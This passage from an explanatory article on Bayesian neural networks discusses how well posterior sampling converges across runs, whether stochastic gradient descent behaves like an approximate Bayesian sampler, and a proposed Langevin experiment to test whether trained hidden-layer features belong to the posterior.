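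To check convergence, they compared the variation between independent runs with the variation within each. By a common criterion, about 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10 and 98% of those for film reviews had converged. Most individual weights also met the criterion, but some clearly differed between runs. These differences need not affect predictions, because swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the function. However, a later analysis of the same samples, in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022), found that accuracy on some corrupted images differed by up to 8% between runs, well beyond the variation within a run. The runs seem to have explored different parts of the posterior.

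These experiments show that the posterior of a modern network can make good predictions. They are weaker evidence that its hidden layers learned anything, because convergence of predictions and weights does not show whether the hidden-layer kernels differ from those under the prior. Runs that agree on ordinary test images may still have different features.

### Stochastic gradient descent as an approximate sampler

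Gradient-trained networks would be better evidence about posteriors if ordinary training were itself a kind of sampling. Langevin training is, by design.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that the batch noise of stochastic gradient descent would have the same effect only if it were uniform and constant. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that, at a constant learning rate, the weights first move towards an optimum and then bounce around it, and that the settings can be tuned so that the bouncing approximates the posterior near that optimum. This local approximation doesn't show how probability is divided between distant optima, which decides between a lazy state and a specialised one.

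*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares functions instead of weights. For several standard architectures and data sets, the researchers estimated the probability that training to zero error produces a particular function, and compared it with the function's posterior probability given zero training error. The two probabilities were strongly correlated, and training mostly found the few functions with high posterior probability. They conclude that stochastic gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian method "to first order", with smaller effects that depend on the optimiser.

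This is good evidence that the prior over functions, more than the optimiser, explains why such networks generalise. It is weaker evidence about features, because a lazy network and a feature-learning one can favour the same functions, and two methods can match on the common functions but differ on the rare, specialised ones.

Researchers still disagree about how much the gap matters. In the comments on the forum post, one commenter expects the posterior probabilities of different regions of weight space to govern much of what training does. Another calls stochastic gradient descent "a meaningfully different thing". Helias and colleagues list topics that a theory of the final distribution cannot address. These include curriculum learning, which relies on the order of the examples, because that order does not affect the posterior for a fixed data set.

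An experiment could help show whether a particular network's trained features belong to the posterior. It would continue running the trained network with weight decay and Langevin noise at the strength its prior implies, and run a second sampler from random weights. If both settle on the same hidden-layer kernel, the trained features probably belong to the posterior. If the trained network loses its features, they came from the training path. If each run stays near its starting kernel, a barrier separates the two states, and comparing their probabilities requires a calculation or a better sampler.
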